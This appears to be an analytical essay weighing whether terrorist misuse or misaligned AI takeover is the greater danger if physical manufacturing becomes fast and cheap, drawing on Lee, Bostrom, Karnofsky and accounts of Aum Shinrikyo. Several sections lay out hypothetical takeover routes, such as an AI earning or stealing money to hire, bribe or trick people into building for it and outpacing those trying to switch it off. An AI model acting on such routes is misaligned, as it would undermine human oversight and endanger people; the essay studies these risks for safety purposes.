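# Terrorist Misuse or Misaligned AI: Which Is the Greater Danger if Transforming the Physical World Becomes Fast and Cheap?

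## The claim and what it assumes

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to mass death in two broad ways. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI, or the things AI makes possible, to do damage. The other is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The most feared outcome of misalignment is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most arguments about takeover concern superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that human-level AI could be enough if such systems came to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources.

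Some sceptics argue that AI takeover should not be our greatest worry, however fast and cheap it becomes to change the physical world. To overpower humanity, an AI would have to make physical changes, which would require machines, factories, weapons or organisms. If such changes stay slow and expensive, as most of them are today, an AI cannot seize power quickly, and people have time to notice and respond. If they become fast and cheap, so that a small group can affordably design, make and deploy physical things at large scale in days or weeks, then terrorists will have the same power, and the sceptics consider them the more pressing danger.

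The conclusion is a ranking. Someone can hold it while believing that superintelligence is coming and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

### Where the argument comes from

The dilemma combines arguments from different sources. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, clearly advocates the slow case. The fast case appears in scattered short remarks and readers' comments, but not in Lee's essays.

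Lee's fullest statement is his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, divides the book's argument into three steps: humans are on a path to superhuman AI, such systems will gain great power over the physical world, and we don't know how to ensure that they use it for good. Lee takes the first step seriously and agrees with much of the third. He thinks the second is the weakest, partly because physical experiments are slow no matter how clever the experimenter is, and partly because a rogue AI would start with few resources, while governments and companies have many and do not want to give them up. He cites the Manhattan Project, in which physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped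 to build the first nuclear weapons, but political leaders, who could mobilise the resources of a state, kept the power.

An earlier essay from November 2023, Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, responds to a scenario in philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI develops atomically precise manufacturing (proposed machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly) and uses it to produce weapons secretly all over the globe. Lee doubts that the technology is possible and expects that it would take years to develop even if it is. The fast case of the dilemma assumes that the technology is possible and can be developed quickly, which raises the question of who besides the AI would own the machines.

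Lee comes closest to that question in a discussion with readers at Understanding AI, one of whom had cited Karnofsky's essay against him. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, trying to build a force that could overpower civilisation. He argued that it would need permits for its factories, and that its recruits would work out what they were building and some would tell the government. If it moved to a deserted island, it would have to build ports and airports first. A network of secret workshops might produce plenty of small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee thought any non-state actor that tried this, "superintelligent or otherwise", would get noticed and stopped.

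With those words Lee puts a rogue AI and human conspirators into one category, and the dilemma depends on that grouping. But he uses it to dismiss both dangers. The obstacles he cites are permits, workers, ports and years of construction. Most of them would disappear for both the AI and the conspirators if physical change became fast and cheap. Lee does not say which of the two would then be worse.

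Some of his readers at Understanding AI do have a view. One of them, Jim, wrote that language models give criminals more powerful tools and that the felons are therefore "the real story". Another thought that AI could become "a potent tool in the wrong hands" and that this was worth worrying about, but found the emergence of a coherent hostile system implausible. Both are newsletter comments that offer no evidence, and neither mentions cheap manufacturing. The economics writer Noah Smith reaches a similar ranking for a different reason. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he expects that an AI able to control the physical world fully would also understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide, so he puts other worries first. His argument is about what such an AI would choose to do. The dilemma would still apply if he were wrong, because it depends on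 who else has the means.

The slow case also rules out only a quick seizure of power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) outlines the standard argument before criticising it, and describes two routes to AI control of the future. One is rapid destruction, for instance through extraordinary skill at designing technology. The other is a gradual accumulation of power and resources by systems that are better than people at getting them. Someone who fears the gradual route can accept everything Lee says about factories and be just as worried.

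Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* goes further. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that the technological pessimists are right and there will be no nanotechnology beyond what biology already does, no runaway self-improvement, and no AI more persuasive than the best human con artist. It still finds "plenty of risk" in a system with fast reactions, perfect memory and superior planning. The essay compares such a system to a company like Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster than ordinary people. It argues that such an entity could threaten humanity's existence "if allowed enough time". The slow case alone doesn't establish whether it would get that time.

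### Caplan and Sumner

An exchange between two economists in 2017 contains much of the intuition behind the fast case. When the news site Vox asked 17 experts about the risks of AI, Bryan Caplan of George Mason University replied that "AI is no more scary than the human beings behind it". He said that people design AI, like domesticated animals, to serve their interests. He considered AI in North Korean hands frightening in the same way as North Korean long-range missiles, but thought the idea of AI turning on mankind was paranoid.

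Scott Sumner, writing at Econlib, was not comforted by the idea that AI is only as bad as the people behind it, because some people are extremely bad. He imagined a successor to the Unabomber, the American terrorist who thought the Industrial Revolution was a mistake. This successor lives in the age of AI and regards humans as a threat to the natural world. The threat of retaliation can deter even a very bad government from using its missiles, but it cannot deter a man who believes he is saving the animal kingdom and is willing to die for it. Sumner also said he feared a nuclear missile much less than a nuclear bomb smuggled into New York inside a bale of marijuana. He asked Caplan's side whether the plan is to restrict AI to governments, or whether everyone assumes that AI will never develop to the point where someone could use it as a weapon of mass destruction.

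The exchange supports the dilemma less than it first appears to. Caplan dismisses misaligned AI outright because he thinks designers get what they design. A sceptic can use the dilemma without that premise and accept that an AI might turn hostile. Sumner never says that a lone extremist is more dangerous than a misaligned AI. He says that a field whose experts disagree so sharply does not know the answer, that this should worry us, and that he will not feel reassured until people such as Bostrom and Stephen Hawking do. In the comments he adds that biotechnology research worries him more than AI research. One of his readers argued the reverse of the dilemma's position, saying that a rogue actor with a weapon of mass destruction was not the real threat compared with an intelligence as far above humans as humans are above bacteria.

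Sumner does establish a consequence of Caplan's own premise. If a tool is as dangerous as the people who hold it, then its danger depends heavily on the worst person who can get it, and every fall in price gives more people access to it.

### Which people, and what kind of catastrophe

Several kinds of people could misuse AI, but the dilemma concerns only terrorists, meaning individuals or groups outside government who would kill on a mass scale. States can do far more damage today, but Sumner thought they could be deterred because they have territory and leaders to lose. A third group is insiders who seek power, such as staff of an AI company, or officials or officers with privileged access to its systems, who would use those systems to take control of one or more countries. They want to rule over people, so they have a reason to keep most of them alive. Their advantage also comes from having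 what others lack, so it shrinks as the technology spreads. Nintil's warning that alignment without resilience can produce "undesirable power imbalances" applies to this group, because a would-be dictator would want an AI that reliably obeys its owners. Cheap and universal tools would therefore make terrorists more dangerous but may make insiders less so, and an argument that lumps the two together as "bad actors" will go wrong.

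The boundary between misuse and misalignment is less clear than the definitions suggest. For simplicity, Nintil gives its imagined AI the explicit goal of making Earth inhospitable to life, and suggests that its makers might be negative utilitarians, who believe that only reducing suffering matters. Under the definitions above this is misuse, since somebody intended the harm, but to everyone else on Earth it would look much like a takeover. The physicist Michael Nielsen goes further, arguing that the power such systems make available matters more than who or what controls it.

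*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes three ways AI could add to offensive power: wider access to existing weapons of mass destruction, help with designing new ones, and superintelligent AI acting as the attacker. In the fast case, the comparison is between terrorists who benefit from the first two and an AI that attacks on its own. The essay also argues that the main cost of some weapons is technical expertise rather than physical material, and that AI labour could supply this expertise. Terrorists might then become more dangerous even if factories, laboratories and supply chains remain as slow as they are now.

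The phrase "more pressing" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a danger will arrive sooner, is more likely, or would do more harm. In this debate, a catastrophe may kill a great many people and still leave humanity able to recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A successful AI takeover would normally be existential, because the loss of control would last, while a terrorist attack could be either kind of catastrophe. Terrorists might therefore strike earlier and more often than any misaligned AI, and kill more people in the first decade, while takeover remained the larger existential risk. Much disagreement about the dilemma may arise because people are making different comparisons.

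### Four assumptions

For the fast case to yield its ranking, four things have to be true.

The claim assumes that the technology will spread widely. Terrorists have the same power as an AI only if they can get the same machines, designs and materials, and a low price does not guarantee that. A device might cost little to run while a few companies or governments control every copy. Sumner raised this possibility when he wondered whether only governments would be allowed AI. Timing also matters. If a handful of laboratories have the technology two years before anyone else, the AI systems inside them will be close to it two years before terrorists are.

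The claim assumes that enough people want mass death. Wanting to kill for a cause is not sufficient, since many causes need a surviving public to persuade or govern. The number of people needed depends on how much harm each can do. If a million people were able to kill on a mass scale, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 63 per cent. With only a thousand such people, it would be about 0.1 per cent. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis relies on a similar assumption about human motives. It holds that at some level of technology civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

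The dilemma assumes that defences will fail against would-be killers. Cheap and fast manufacturing would also be available to the police and to those who make vaccines, filters, sensors and shelters. If defenders can use the new tools at least as well as attackers, even a large number of would-be killers might not cause many deaths. For the dilemma to hold, attackers must succeed often enough, or do enough harm in a single attack, to outweigh whatever a misaligned AI might do.

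Finally, AI must gain no special advantage from the same tools. If a misaligned AI could do much more with cheap manufacturing than a terrorist could, because it designed the machines, works faster, or runs as many cooperating copies, then cheap manufacturing raises both dangers and we can no longer use the dilemma to tell which is greater. Karnofsky's scenario directly challenges this assumption, since few terrorist groups could hope to rival civilisation in numbers and resources. A sceptic can defend the assumption with an argument from Lee, who questions whether the best AI would be dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". He expects rival laboratories to catch up with any leader within months, which would leave people with capable systems to help them. Some of Lee's readers objected that a second-best AI strong enough to contain the best one would also be strong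 enough to destroy us, and that asking for its help would not make it care about us more.

Lee's reply creates a difficulty for a sceptic who wants to defend the whole dilemma. If people with good AI can hold off a superintelligence that has cheap factories, they ought to be able to hold off a few dozen terrorists with the same factories. The sceptic needs to explain why the same defenders would fail against the terrorists. One possible reason is that terrorists are numerous, hidden among ordinary people and indifferent to their own survival, whereas a rogue AI needs data centres that somebody can find and switch off.

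## How fast and cheap changes to the physical world could become

The fast case matters only if someone can get from an idea to a physical effect quickly. They have to design something, test it, obtain materials, manufacture it, transport it and deploy it. More intelligence helps with some of these steps far more than with others. Design is mostly thinking, so AI can shorten it greatly. Testing involves waiting for a reaction to finish, a culture to grow or a part to wear out. Materials come from mines and suppliers, and manufacturing needs machines that already exist. A container ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific even if an AI plans the voyage. Deployment often requires other people to cooperate, or at least not to notice.

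Good planning can still save time in the slow steps. Suppose a project needs 50 rounds of testing, each with one day of thinking and six days of building and measuring, for a total of 350 days. An AI that thinks instantly but needs just as many rounds would finish in 300 days. An AI that thinks no faster than people, but chooses its tests so well that it needs only ten rounds, would finish in 70. Running tests in parallel also helps, but only when they don't depend on each other's results. How much physical bottlenecks would slow a very intelligent designer therefore depends largely on how many rounds it would need.

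### How many tests a smarter designer needs

Lee thinks an AI would need to run many experiments. His 2023 essay at Understanding AI cites Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in his search for a light bulb filament and called genius one per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration. A reader replied that computers are very good at perspiration, since they are tireless and work far faster than people. Lee answered that he meant physical experiments. A million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. One commenter granted that this was a strong point against scenarios in which an AI develops nanotechnology almost overnight.

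Another reader disagreed, regarding physical tests as a shortcut for designers who lack the computing power to simulate everything. Lee responded that nobody will ever simulate a rocket launch atom by atom, so every simulation has to simplify, and only a real launch shows whether the simplifications were right. A supplier might also send a part that does not match its specification. The reader pointed to the data from past tests, and to skyscrapers, which engineers get right the first time without first seeing prototypes collapse. He asked why, if planning can cut the number of tests from many to one, it could not cut it to zero. He added that a hostile AI could still run some tests, as long as they were few and quick enough for it to stay ahead of the people trying to stop it.

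Bostrom told Lee in an interview that a clever designer can search a huge space of possible designs for one that will work even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. This approach has limits because more computation does not always improve predictions. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* questions how far even unlimited computing power would make the world predictable. In many systems, a tiny error in measuring the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless.

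I think the skyscraper example is weaker than it looks, and the report's own comparison turns on why.

Engineers can trust their models of steel and concrete because earlier generations tested those materials and sometimes learned from buildings that collapsed. A simulation is only as reliable as the data behind it, so the readers' reply works well for things similar to what people have already built, but much less well for a new kind of machine. An AI that wants to invent a new technology therefore needs many more tests than a terrorist who is content with a familiar weapon. Once a design is proven, anyone who obtains it can skip most of the testing.

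### What automated laboratories can do

Self-driving laboratories offer some evidence on this dispute. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes them as combining automated equipment with algorithms that use earlier results to choose the next experiment. One system, PoLARIS, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*, it mixed chemicals in tiny flowing droplets, measured each product and adjusted the next recipe. Researchers from North Carolina State University and Brown University had chosen the ingredients and the property to improve. They published the results in May 2026. The material still needs more development before industry can use it.

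PoLARIS was fast partly because its chemistry was fast, but experiments on living things take longer. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave a system about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast, from which it generated 1,933 hypotheses. A language model designed experiments to test some of them, and robots did much of the physical work. The yeast still had to grow for about 20 hours each time, according to *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), a Russian account of the same study. People prepared the solutions, carried some of the plates between machines and checked the plans for safety.

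One of the system's mistakes bears directly on Lee's argument. It predicted that the amino acid lysine would make yeast less tolerant of a high concentration of sugar, but in the experiment lysine protected the cells. Yeast is among the most thoroughly studied organisms, and the system had a large database about it, yet only the experiment revealed the error. A better system might have made the correct prediction. This one found its hypotheses with a rule-finding algorithm and planned its experiments with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed.

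Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry has 60,000 square feet of robotic laboratory space and more than 80 major instruments, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). Its software turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands for the instruments, and mobile robots carry samples between them. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has a laboratory where robots replace the benches. Riddle (2026) writes in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* that such laboratories aim to take over the most laborious and time-consuming tasks.

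*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) points out that laboratory robots run around the clock, but graduate students still have to repair them. A wrong command in a laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard, whereas a chatbot's false sentence may do no harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds that AI agents can complete parts of the experimental cycle within a limited apparatus, but that this does not make them general scientists who can work unattended. Some laboratories connect their instruments well but can handle only a narrow range of physical tasks. Others have dexterous equipment that is hard to connect to an AI agent.

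*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that experiments also cost far more than generating text and that their results are noisy. Algorithms can already propose materials faster than laboratories can make and measure them. In *Science* in August 2026, Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University suggested linking laboratories so that they learn from one another's results and repeat fewer experiments. That would reduce the number of rounds as well as the time each one takes. But it would not shorten the time needed to open a mine or build a factory, and none of these projects shows AI doing that.

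### Supply chains

Even a well-tested design needs parts, and people who take AI takeover seriously disagree about how much this would delay a superintelligence. Some argue that the fastest takeover scenarios leave out logistics. They think technology that frees an AI from long supply chains may be possible, but would take at least a year of physical experiments to develop. AI systems learned games such as Go by playing themselves millions of times, and each loss used few resources, whereas a failed physical experiment uses up time and materials and may attract attention.

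Others reply that an AI could use human supply chains before it replaced them. It could earn or steal money and then hire, bribe or trick people into working for it, perhaps within weeks. They also think a supply chain could be much simpler than today's, which companies have designed to minimise cost. For instance, an AI could make chips with machines that draw circuits with an electron beam. These machines are slow but easier to build than the most advanced commercial equipment, and an AI could make up for their slowness by building millions of them. Neither side expects an AI to run a chip industry alone straight away, but they disagree about whether it would need to and whether it could survive without humans in the meantime.

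### Atomically precise manufacturing

A machine that could build almost anything from simple local ingredients would remove much of the supply chain. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised this idea in the 1980s. Today's factories cut, melt, mould and etch materials without controlling how individual atoms are arranged. Drexler proposed machines that would bring reactive molecules together at chosen positions, so that chemical bonds form only where the design requires them. Tiny machines would make small parts, and larger ones would join these into bigger parts and then ordinary objects. A system that could make all its own components could also copy itself.

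Cells already do something similar. Their ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids in the order specified by an RNA molecule. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) cites ribosomes as a proof of principle. It also mentions scanning tunnelling microscopes, which can move individual atoms, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded for work on molecules whose movements chemists can control.

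The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines could not work because their "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, and so would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that ribosomes and enzymes assemble molecules without fingers of that kind. But ribosomes work in water and produce a limited range of soft materials, so they show that molecular machines can build things, but not that rigid machines could build hard objects in bulk. Moving a few atoms with a microscope doesn't show that either. Umbrello and Baum conclude that the technology may never exist, but that nobody should dismiss the possibility that it will.

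In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann use a four-level scale that Drexler and Dennis Pamlin proposed in 2013. The lowest level includes chemical synthesis and biotechnology, which already exist. The highest is high-volume atomically precise manufacturing, where Peterson et al. expect the more substantial risks. They estimated that it was "decades in the future", but that was before language models could plan laboratory work. They also expect engineers to be able to simulate the machines for this kind of manufacturing well before anyone can build them. AI could lengthen that gap if it speeds up design more than construction.

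Developing the technology would probably cost far more than using it. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the 1990s, estimates that a serious development effort would cost billions of dollars, and calls it foolish to expect success from a small team in the near term. But a country with factories that could copy themselves could repeatedly double its arsenal at very little cost. The paper also expects other countries to follow the leader within a few years. If this is right, terrorists would have to buy, steal or copy the technology after a state or a large company had developed it.

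Umbrello and Baum try to work out whether the technology would be good for the world overall. They write its total value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

Here G stands for material wealth, ε for the environment, M for military effects, Σ for other surveillance, A for artificial intelligence, S for space travel and X for everything else. They consider the terms too uncertain to quantify, so they estimate only each one's sign and rough size. They expect big environmental benefits because the technology could make solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air much cheaper. They also think that cheap precision weapons might lead states to give up nuclear ones.

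Umbrello and Baum list violence by rogue actors among the largest negative effects. Small groups could build powerful arsenals, and smaller weapons would be easier to hide. But the same technology could provide better sensors to find those weapons and faster vaccines against biological attacks. Umbrello and Baum tentatively expect the military effects to be positive overall, partly because few rogue actors want to cause destruction on a global scale. Their judgement depends on how many such people there are, which they don't estimate.

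Their entry for AI is also negative, because atomically precise manufacturing could produce faster computers, which might let an AI improve itself more quickly and leave people less time to train it to behave well. In their assessment, then, the same technology makes both rogue actors and misaligned AI more dangerous, which does not support the sceptics' claim that terrorists are the greater danger.

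### Biology already copies itself

Biotechnology could make fast physical change possible without Drexler's machines. Peterson and colleagues call it "nature's nanotechnology" because living cells already contain molecular machines that copy themselves. Some bacteria can double in about 20 minutes under ideal conditions. They feed on cheap materials, repair some of their own errors and reproduce without a factory.

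Biology is more limited than the technology Drexler imagined. Cells cannot grow a jet engine or a computer chip, and a new organism has to survive in conditions its designer may not fully understand. But someone who wants to kill people does not need a general-purpose factory. A pathogen multiplies inside its victims and passes from one to the next, so manufacture, transport and deployment can happen without further work by the attacker. This does not settle how much skill the earlier steps demand or whether AI lets novices complete them.

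This weakens the case that physical change will stay slow. The permits, ports and heavy equipment that Lee cites are obstacles for anyone, human or AI, who wants to build an army, but much smaller ones for anyone who wants to start an epidemic. Physical change could therefore be fast and cheap in biology while it remains slow and expensive almost everywhere else. Peterson and colleagues note that a world safe from attacks with advanced nanotechnology would also be safe from biological attacks, because advanced nanotechnology could do everything that biotechnology can. Safety from biological attacks, however, would not guarantee safety from attacks with advanced nanotechnology.

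### Growth by doubling

Self-copying machines are powerful because they grow exponentially. A system that starts with mass M₀ and doubles every τ days has a mass of M₀ × 2^(t/τ) after t days. Growing from 1 kilogram to 1 million tonnes, a billionfold increase, takes about 30 doublings, because 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. That would take 30 weeks if the system doubled every week, or 30 years if it doubled every year.

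The starting size makes little difference. A rival who begins with a tonne instead of a kilogram is only ten doublings ahead, or ten weeks if the equipment doubles weekly. Most of the growth also comes at the end. The system that starts at a kilogram and doubles weekly weighs about a tonne after 10 weeks and about 1,000 tonnes after 20, and it produces half of its final mass in the last week. People who notice it at 1,000 tonnes have ten weeks to respond before it grows another thousandfold, whereas they would have ten years if it doubled yearly.

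The calculation leaves out energy. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that an AI would face the same physical limits as we do and would need an energy industry to affect the world. Suppose that each new kilogram takes 100 megajoules to make, more than steel needs today and less than aluminium. In its last week, the fast system would make about 500,000 tonnes and need around 83 gigawatts, about the output of 80 large nuclear reactors. Solar panels that average 40 watts per square metre would have to cover about 2,000 square kilometres to supply that. The yearly system would need about 1.6 gigawatts in its final year. Such fast growth would be difficult to power and even more difficult to hide, although a weapon could weigh far less than a million tonnes.

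In that last week the system would also need at least 70,000 tonnes of raw material a day, roughly a large bulk carrier's full load. If it could make 99 per cent of its own mass but had to buy the rest, for example as computer chips, it would need 10,000 tonnes of chips by the end. The supply of chips would then limit how fast the system could grow, however quickly the rest of it could copy itself.

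A low error rate slows copying only slightly if the system can detect faulty copies and discard them. If 90 per cent of copies work, the system needs about 32 cycles instead of 30. If only 10 per cent work, it needs about 217, so a plan that should have taken 30 weeks takes more than four years. Undetected faults are worse, because each faulty machine may pass its faults on to its copies.

### Speed, cost and skill

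"Fast and cheap" covers speed and cost, but the sceptics' argument also depends on how much skill the user still needs. Speed is the time between deciding to do something and seeing its effect. Cost includes the price of developing a technology and the price of using it. Skill is what the user has to know, or be able to do by hand, even with help from AI.

These three do not have to fall at the same time. PoLARIS completes an experiment every six minutes, but specialists had to build it and decide what it should look for. Carnegie Mellon's software accepts requests in ordinary language, which reduces the skill its users need, but the university owns the instruments and can decide who uses them. A self-copying factory might be cheap to run and still cost billions to invent. Lee adds in the comments at Understanding AI that some knowledge inside companies is tacit, meaning workers have it but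 could not put it into words. Someone without that knowledge may be unable to make a design work, even if anyone can download it.

Skill requirements can also drop suddenly. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, which was among the most sophisticated malicious programs in the world when it appeared. Once people understood how it worked, attackers who could never have written it themselves reused it. Physical technology is harder to copy than software, unless the machines can follow a design file without expert supervision.

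Terrorists gain most when cost and skill requirements fall, because more people can then attempt an attack. Speed may matter less to them, since a group can spend years preparing if nobody notices. A superintelligent AI would already have most of the skill, so easier tools would add little to its power. Speed would help it far more, because people would have less time to discover what it was doing and switch it off. A technology that became fast but stayed expensive or difficult would therefore strengthen a misaligned AI well before it reached terrorists, while a slow one that anybody could afford and operate would help terrorists first.

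## How many people would use such power to kill on a mass scale

Almost nobody wants to kill thousands of strangers. But if billions of people could do it, even the tiny share who want to would be a large number of people.

### Easy nukes

The best-known version of this argument is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It begins in September 1933, when Leo Szilard read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough.

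Bostrom finds no good solution. Szilard could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed students would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide or overlook some of them. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would blow up many cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant police surveillance. In the pessimistic one, they fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

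Bostrom generalises from this story in his vulnerable world hypothesis. He thinks some future technology might have the same effect in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly the world as it is. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, and countries have no dependable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a small share of them, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

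Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of humanity, that death toll would be more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. About seven billion people would still be alive, so an attack could confirm the hypothesis without being an existential catastrophe. Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

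Bostrom does not argue that terrorists are a greater danger than AI. They matter most to what he calls a type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. Civilisation could also be vulnerable because ordinary motives push people towards disaster, as when two nuclear powers each fear that the other will strike first. Bostrom includes a race to build superintelligence in this second group, since a leading developer might launch an unsafe system rather than lose its lead.

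The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a disease that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

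### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose N people have the means to carry out an attack, and each has a chance q of doing so in a given year. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody attacks is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would kill on a mass scale whatever the punishment. If one person in a million would, and such people take ten years on average to act and always succeed, q is about one in ten million, which is the value we use here.

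| People with the means (N) | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | The same chance if police stop 99% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 100 | near certainty | 63% |

A million capable people would produce one attack a decade on average, while a billion would produce one about every four days. The last column shows why ordinary policing looks hopeless to people who take the hypothesis seriously, and why Bostrom turns to far more intrusive surveillance and stronger global governance. With a billion capable people, even police who stopped 99 of every 100 attacks would face a 63 per cent chance each year that at least one would succeed.

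The formula gives the chance of at least one attack, which equals the chance of devastation only if a single attack is enough to cause it. If each attack killed a million people, 100 attacks a year would take 12 years to kill 1.2 billion, and governments would be unlikely to wait that long to respond.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about as likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range covers almost four factors of ten. Halving the number of such people changes the outcome only if the technology's destructiveness falls within one particular factor of two, which is about 8 per cent of the range on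 a logarithmic scale. If the technology is less destructive than that, even the full number would be too few to devastate civilisation, and if it is more destructive, half of them would be enough.

### People do not act independently

The formula assumes that would-be attackers' outcomes are independent, but some of what determines q is common to all of them. This matters most when the formula puts the risk near 100 per cent. Suppose q is equally likely to be two in ten million or zero, with zero being the case where the attack includes some step that nobody who wants to kill ever masters. The average is still one in ten million. With a million capable people, the yearly risk falls only from 9.5 to 9.1 per cent, but with a billion it falls from near certainty to 50 per cent. Even with a very large population, we can therefore be nearly certain of an attack only if we are confident that q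 is not zero.

Deterrence lowers q for many people at once, but Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues in *Strategic Terrorism* (2013) that it works poorly on terrorists. He says that states often cannot find the people they would need to punish, and that some groups want reprisals, which win them sympathy. He asks Americans to imagine that Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had attacked another country, and that its army had then struck his home town of Pendleton, New York. Americans would have called him a lone nutcase who represented nobody in Pendleton. Bostrom, like Sumner, thinks some people would attack even if the police caught every perpetrator.

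Detection makes the chances depend on one another in a different way, because one arrest may stop a whole network and a first attack puts everyone on alert. But police can only raid places they know about, so detection protects a country better against an organisation with members and buildings than against unconnected individuals.

Imitation, by contrast, would increase the number of attacks. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind the idea would be familiar everywhere, and more people would consider it. Myhrvold cites, as an example of imitation, the many videos of beheadings that terrorists put online after 2002. If each attack inspires an average of 0.5 others, the eventual total is twice what it would be without imitation. At 0.9 the total is ten times as large, and at one or more it keeps growing until something stops it. Imitation does not affect the chance of a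 first attack, which is all the formula measures, but it could easily determine how many people die.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Few groups that have tried to kill on a mass scale have had as much money as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts that Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert, later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally decided that they should bring it on. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

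The cult had plenty of people and money. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, puts its worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and reports one leader's estimate that it was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995. Believers donated money and paid up to tens of thousands of dollars to attend courses. The cult also assembled and sold computers, ran restaurants and made illegal drugs. It threatened to set up compounds in towns unless the authorities paid it to stay away, and several towns paid. In Russia, it paid well-placed officials as much as $12 million.

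According to Bleek, only about a dozen people in the cult's inner circle carried out its crimes themselves. Others helped run the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were for. The killing began on a small scale. After a follower accidentally drowned in 1988, Asahara had the body burned in secret to avoid attention. Members then murdered the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer for the families of cult members, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone involved to leave.

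Between 1990 and 1995 the cult repeatedly attempted biological attacks, none of which is known to have harmed anyone. In June 1994 it killed seven people with nerve gas in Matsumoto. In March 1995 it used nerve gas again on five Tokyo subway trains, injuring almost 3,800 people and killing 12, a death toll that later rose to 14. Within 48 hours police were raiding its buildings all over Japan, and in the following weeks they arrested more than 200 key members.

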